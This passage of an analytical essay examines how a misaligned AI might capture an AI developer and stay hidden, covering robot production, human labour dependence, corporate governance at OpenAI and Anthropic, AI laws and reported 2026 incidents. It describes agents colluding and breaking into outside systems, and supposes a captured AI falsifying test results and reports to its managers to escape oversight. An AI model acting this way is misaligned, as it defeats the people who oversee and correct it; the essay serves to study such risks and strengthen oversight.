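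Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots in use. He recalls visiting a company whose delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour, seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. Cotra asks whether the trend could be extrapolated once robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably, but says it is much harder to predict when a machine will become reliable enough.

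They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down, which is common in chip factories. Lee thinks a factory in Taiwan runs on thousands of people who each know, say, which settings stop one machine from going wrong. Cotra argues that this might not hold AI back for long, because companies could train AI on these jobs to profit from automating them, and more intelligent AI could do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that automating them would be profitable, since factories have probably automated most of the routine work already, and replacing the remaining staff might save their salaries without producing many more chips.

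Lee might be right about each factory but underestimate how quickly the industry as a whole could change. Collier points out that efforts to build chip factories outside Taiwan keep running short of trained people. If AI could supply what those people know, its owners would gain whole new factories, which are worth far more than the salaries saved.

Finally, Cotra raises the possibility that very intelligent AI could skip robots altogether by directing laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She doesn't think anyone can put the chance of this very low. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find something, but he thinks it might take decades. He compares it to flight, where engineers can build an airliner but not a bird that lands on a branch.

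### What robot makers have built so far

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number has risen quickly, although estimates differ. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that one research firm counted 19,100 shipped worldwide and another counted more than 22,000, close to four times as many as a year earlier. A Chinese trade group claims more than 30,000 for China alone. The head of another industry body claims more than 40,000, according to Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

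IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports shipments of more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of the year, based on figures from the research firm Counterpoint. That suggests about 50,000 for the year. If production then doubled every year and no robot ever wore out, the world would have 10 million humanoids in 2033 and 100 million in 2036, which matches Cotra's ten years. If production kept quadrupling, the world would pass 100 million in 2032. But short trends from a small base seldom continue for that long, and the robots would wear out.

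The robots' current uses are better evidence for Lee. Most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while use in factories and warehouses was still at the trial stage. But La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that a robot from the American company Figure worked for 11 months at a BMW plant, where it helped produce more than 30,000 vehicles. Tesla has begun making its Optimus robot and aims for 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, though its chief executive, Elon Musk, warned investors that growth would be slow and that reliability, the problem Lee expected, was still a central obstacle.

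Even Tesla's target is only about a twelfth of the million robots a month that the special zones in *AI 2027* produce a year later. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A captured American developer would have to buy robots from a rival country or wait for American factories to catch up. A captured Chinese developer would be much better placed. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that one Chinese company doubled its total output from 5,000 to 10,000 robots in two weeks, though it sells them for homes and shops.

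### How many people AI could manage with

The number of people AI needs might fall sharply long before it reaches zero. Cotra describes a stage in between, when robots do most of the physical work and unskilled people do the rest, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI can tell them what to do. She asks whether a few thousand such people could be enough. Lee thinks an AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everybody, but that doing so would take tens of millions of people. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there for the other 1%. The same goes for telephone poles, forests and the crawl spaces under buildings, and one person can't be in all of those places.

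The more workers AI needed, the more guards it would take to force them to work. If one guard could supervise 50 workers, controlling 10 million workers would take 200,000 guards, about as many as a large country's army. Controlling 5,000 would take 100. The guards would also be people, at least at first, and some might refuse.

Nobody knows how many people today's AI needs to keep it running. Cotra's figure of tens of millions is a guess, and she wants researchers to map every job in the chain, from power stations to chip factories, and track how the total changes. A government could pay for such a study now, and it would probably be the best early warning that people were losing this safeguard.

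### Why needing workers is different from obeying them

AI's dependence on human workers protects people only if the workers know what they are supporting, want to stop it and can act together. While a developer's capture was secret, workers would meet none of these conditions. The crew at a gas power station sells electricity to a grid and doesn't know which computers use it. A technician who replaces broken servers gets tickets from a scheduling program, and a ticket written by misaligned AI would look the same to her. Millions of people already work for owners they have never heard of, and they don't have to agree with those owners' plans.

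If the capture became known, a small number of people could do a great deal to stop the AI, because it needs every part of its supply chain to keep working. The staff of one control room could stop a data centre. But workers elsewhere in the chain might not join them, and the AI might prepare for a refusal. In 1974 a strike by British coal miners helped to bring down a government that had put industry on a three-day week to save electricity. Before the next national strike, in 1984, the government built up large stocks of coal at power stations, and the miners went back to work after a year without a deal. The AI could stockpile chips and memory in the same way. Electricity is much harder to store, so the people who run the grid would keep their leverage longest.

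People have also stayed in charge of workers they couldn't do without. The citizens of ancient Sparta lived on food grown by the helots, enslaved people who greatly outnumbered them. They controlled the helots of Messenia for roughly 300 years, until another city, Thebes, invaded and freed them. But the Spartans could use force themselves, while an AI without robots would have to rely on human soldiers. Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with taking orders through an earpiece, and a modern population with phones and a free press would be much harder to control than the helots.

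AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would then stop running. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argues that extinction would be harder to bring about than many people believe. According to The Sociable's account of RAND's report, AI would have to want to cause extinction, get into key physical systems, deceive or persuade people, and be able to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks a plan would fail if any one of these were missing, but ConsumerAffairs quotes his warning that people are developing these capabilities, "even if unintentionally".

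AI's need for human maintainers would delay human extinction but not rule it out. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that AI would have no need to hurry, because once people lost control they would probably never regain it. Cotra similarly thinks that AI could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

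It is harder to say whether that kind of control would last. As long as AI needed tens of millions of people, they would have some way to regain their influence, even if using it was dangerous. The AI would have to stay in control until it no longer needed them. If people had a 1% chance each month of discovering what was happening and ending it, the AI's chance of lasting ten years, Cotra's estimate of the time to self-sufficiency, would be 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. Its chance of lasting 50 years, Lee's median, would be about 0.2%.

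The monthly chance would probably fall, though, as robots replaced the people best placed to act, such as technicians at data centres and engineers at power stations. An AI with influence over governments and investors would also try to shorten the wait by encouraging automation, which many companies already want for profit.

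## Whether owners, boards and regulators would notice and act

An AI that had to stay hidden for years would need to avoid detection by the people who oversee its developer. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, shareholders can replace directors, and governments can fine a company or ban its products. The protection they offer depends on what they can see, what they can order, how fast they can act, and who prepares the information they rely on.

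### The board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. A nonprofit board that owed no duty to investors then controlled OpenAI, and the votes of four directors were enough to dismiss him. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

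By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

In 2023 OpenAI's directors could dismiss Sam Altman in an afternoon, but the decision needed the support of staff and investors to last, and it was reversed after four days. An order to stop using a captured developer's AI would also need support, because staff would have to carry it out and give up the system that did most of their work. They might accept this if the directors showed them convincing evidence. In 2023 the directors explained very little, so Altman's supporters had no reason to change their minds.

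Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, rejected the criticism and pointed to a law firm's review, which had found that Altman's dismissal was not about product safety. Even if Toner was wrong about Altman's candour, her account shows how little directors can check for themselves. The board had this difficulty although it had an unusual legal duty to put humanity first, the company had fewer than 800 people, and no misaligned AI was involved.

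### OpenAI since the recapitalisation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained several conditions before letting the change go ahead.

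The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including stopping a model's release, even if the company's own rules would allow the release. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. This gives him some distance from the company's commercial decisions, though nearly all the other Foundation directors initially sat on both boards.

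Stopping a release would keep a captured developer's newest model from customers, but the company could still use it internally. The committee would also have to judge the model from the company's own tests. As an observer, Kolter is entitled to the same papers as the directors. That helps if managers are hiding something from him, but not if the papers themselves are misleading.

The conditions may not last. An expert told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement, should its structure make it hard to list its shares at a good price.

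### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic divides power among several groups. Only one of its five classes of shares is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Two of the others contain a single share each.

| Who holds the shares | What they can decide | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the directors whom the trust doesn't choose | A majority of them must agree |
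| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one Class T share | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No vote on general matters and no part in daily management |
| Employees other than the co-founders, through Class E | Certain limited matters | No general vote |
| Public investors, through Class A | The other 49.9% of the general vote | They can't outvote the founders' share |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google, mostly through Class N | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Their shares gain a vote only if they sell them to an outsider |

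The trust has up to five members, who have no financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg lists four trustees and an empty seat. The chairman, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors they choose could do so by voting together. The founders couldn't use their 50.1% of the vote to remove those directors. If the founders are evenly split, their share follows the way public investors vote, so those investors could then decide a general shareholder vote.

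A vacancy can remove the trust's majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed seven board seats on 7 October, before Anthropic published its prospectus. The trust had the right to fill four, but one of those was vacant, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Others can also overrule the trust, but outsiders don't know exactly how. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes an earlier safeguard that let a large majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without its consent. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. According to loops, the company's charter in early October did not contain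 this mechanism, so it was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

Anthropic added the founders' share to its prospectus after the first draft, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compared seven drafts. Unlike the trust's share, which has no end date, the founders' share will disappear after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. However, Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports a further wait of 450 days before the company takes the share back.

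These rules protect Anthropic's purpose against impatient investors, and to some extent against its own founders. They deal with conflicts between people who want different things. In a captured developer, the founders, trustees, directors and staff could all want AI to be safe and all be wrong about what their AI was doing, so none would have any reason to overrule the others.

The rules would start to matter if one person became suspicious. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) traces the chain of control from the trustees to the directors they choose, then to managers, then to the staff who build and run the model. If a trustee heard a worrying story from an engineer, she would have to convince the other trustees, who would have to convince or replace directors, who would have to give managers an order that the staff would follow. If each of the four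 groups had an 80% chance of cooperating, the order would take effect only about 41% of the time. Strong evidence would raise all four chances.

The trustees also receive advance notice of certain important board decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. That would warn them of a merger or a change of purpose, but capture can happen without a board decision. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Experienced outsiders may be good at noticing evasive managers, but they are less likely to notice that a safety test measured the wrong thing.

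### Reviews that come back clean either way

A director who became suspicious would probably ask for a review. The review would be informative only if its result could depend on whether the company's AI was honest. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI is deceiving the company's staff. If the company's own systems search the records and draft the report, the report will be reassuring whether or not the AI is deceptive, so she should still think the chance is 5% after reading it.

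Now suppose she hires outsiders with their own tools, who would catch a deceptive AI 60% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one 5% of the time. If they raise the alarm, the chance that the AI is deceptive becomes

(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 39%.

The probability of a problem is 39% if the outside reviewers report one and about 2% if they find nothing. Both results are useful, but at 39% the reviewers are still more likely to be wrong than right, and a board would need a good deal of courage to halt its best model on that basis. It would probably do better to order a second review by different people and limit what the AI can do in the meantime.

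Directors have the authority to hire such people, but they seldom have a reason to do so while the business is going well, and a chief executive who sincerely trusted the AI might take the request as a slight.

### Which laws reach an in-house model

In their 2025 report, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", but they found some room to build it. They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and concluded that officials could usually read "deploy" to cover more than a commercial release. A few definitions mentioned internal use explicitly. Stix and colleagues also looked at other dangerous industries, where rules on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides limit who may handle a substance inside the organisation, so oversight can begin before a sale.

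California filled part of the gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety plan that covers the risk of catastrophe from their own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets round their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months.

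The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One listed incident is close to capture. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Loss of control counts as a separate kind of incident only if it kills or injures someone, so a break-in by agents could fall outside the list if it hurt nobody.

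California's SB 53 lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million per violation but gives it no power to switch off a model. Anthropic takes in that much revenue within minutes. A stronger bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those a company makes reasonably and in good faith. This is fair to the staff, but it means that a misaligned AI could control a developer without anyone there breaking the law. The staff would believe the summary that the AI drafted and send it to California, and the state could not prosecute the AI because it is not a legal person.

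New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version closely follows California's approach, so it should cover internal models in much the same way, and it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois has turned to audits, which can catch things that a summary leaves out if the auditor looks at original records. But an audit of whether a developer follows its own safety plan will check little about internal agents if the plan barely covers them.

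The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. The Legal 500 puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, so the maximum fine based on that year would be about $140 million. A fine based on 2026 revenue could be several times larger.

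The AI Act has limited reach because it applies mainly to models that a company places on the European market and exempts research and testing before that point. A model that an American developer used only for its own research would probably fall outside it. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 goes somewhat further. Signatories are expected to assess serious risks throughout a model's development and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it.

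All of these reporting deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so they don't apply to incidents its people never find. They would have made a difference in a case where managers knew something and preferred to keep it quiet.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators working in a developer's offices could see far more than a regulator who reads a quarterly summary. Amodei proposed this arrangement in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as confirming that the company will accept evaluators even if other developers don't, but that any slowing of AI development would have to be industry-wide. The White House accord, signed later that month, adds outside auditors but is also voluntary.

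Embedded evaluators would have direct access to internal models, whereas most of the laws cover them only through paperwork. The evaluators couldn't order anyone to stop, so they would have to persuade managers or directors, or go to a government or the press, and their contracts might restrict what they could say.

Their value would depend on whether they chose what to look at. People at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts of AI activity a week, and automated monitors choose most of what reaches them. Suppose instead that evaluators picked transcripts at random, that one in 10,000 contained signs of a hidden purpose, and that a reader would recognise the signs half the time. Fifty transcripts a week would give them about a 12% chance of finding anything in a year. A team of 20, each reading ten transcripts a day for 250 days, would get through 50,000, and their chance would be

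1 − (1 − 0.00005)^50,000 ≈ 92%.

If readers recognised the signs only one time in ten, because the AI was careful about what it wrote down, the chance of detection would be about 39%. This assumes that the transcripts are genuine. A company could help ensure that by sending its logs, as agents produce them, to a machine that only the evaluators control. Twenty skilled readers would cost a developer a few million dollars a year, a tiny fraction of what it spends on compute. Giving up secrecy would be harder, because the transcripts would also contain the company's best research ideas.

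### The break-ins of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested how quickly developers notice when their own agents access systems they shouldn't. The table lists the main dated cases. The dates come from OpenAI's and METR's reports on the Hugging Face attack, Anadolu Agency's reporting on Anthropic, and Press Trust of India and Associated Press reporting on OpenAI's September disclosures.

| Developer and what its agents reached | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
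|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: three outside organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI: American government websites, which agents probed | Over the summer | By 25 September | By 25 September, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI: an outside chatbot, during a training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September, from OpenAI |

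Agents also reached Australia's Medicare portal, and Google had its own incident in a test in May. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case.

The Hugging Face attack is the best documented case. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had all of this on its own machines, but did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended, four days after the victim had announced the break-in.

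Anthropic's three cases took longer to become public. The earliest dated from April and was disclosed on 30 July, at least three months later. The agents were in tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly, and they had not been told to hide. A misaligned AI that was trying to hide would presumably leave less evidence.

In fairness, the developers were looking, and they published embarrassing details that they could have tried to bury. Each disclosure made other companies more likely to check their own records. But the incidents suggest that, in mid-2026, a developer could run hundreds of agents for days without any of its people knowing what the agents were doing.

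### When people did stop

Managers acted on what they learned. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted its outside cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. Meta said it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

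OpenAI went further in September. It said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident it had better safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked the decision to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to the agents that had probed government websites. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

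These decisions are good evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for developers to stop. No court or regulator ordered them. OpenAI gave up a product launch over a fault that customers might not have noticed for some time, while its rivals were still selling new models.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI's largest run restarted on 28 August, and its next reported incident came 23 days later. A two-week pause would matter little to an AI that was prepared to wait for years. It could even help the AI, since managers who had paused once and added safeguards might feel justified in trusting the system more.

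A captured developer would differ from an ordinary one mainly in what its managers knew. OpenAI's managers shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because a test gave a bad result and the result reached them intact. In a captured developer, the misaligned AI would have run the test and summarised the result. A perfect score might look odd, so the AI could instead report a modest problem, propose a fix and present results showing that the fix had worked. The managers would then go ahead in good faith, even if they were careful enough to have shelved a model a month earlier.

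The pauses of 2026 therefore show that managers at these companies will stop when they see a reason to. It is still unclear whether anyone would show them such a reason if a developer were captured.

### Witnesses the company doesn't control

Some of the information came from outside the developer, where its AI could not control it. Hugging Face discovered the July attack on its own network and announced it before OpenAI had worked out who was responsible. Even if every record inside OpenAI had been false, the company would still have had to explain why a victim's logs pointed to its machines.

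Competitors can also notice and report problems. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models, and each reported faults in the other's. But they tested models that were already on sale. A rival can't test a system that its developer keeps in-house, so this check is weakest against the models that matter most for capture.

Staff and journalists have exposed things that managers had kept internal. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. Executives had told employees and the board that April but had not told the public. The case shows that a secret can come out when hundreds of people know it, but this one took about 15 months, and the directors also kept quiet during that time.

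SB 53 now protects staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to offer them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. How much that helps depends on how many employees see anything worth reporting. Suppose 50 people come across a worrying result, and each has a 2% chance of taking it outside the company. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

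If AI handles so much of the work that only five people see the result instead of 50, the chance that someone speaks up falls to about 10%. Nobody would have to threaten or silence the other 45, because they would have been working on something else.

Victims are the most reliable of these witnesses, because they have their own records and a motive to use them. They would be little help against an AI like Agent-5, which mostly gives advice. Exposing such an AI would depend on staff, and on how much of its work they could still see for themselves.
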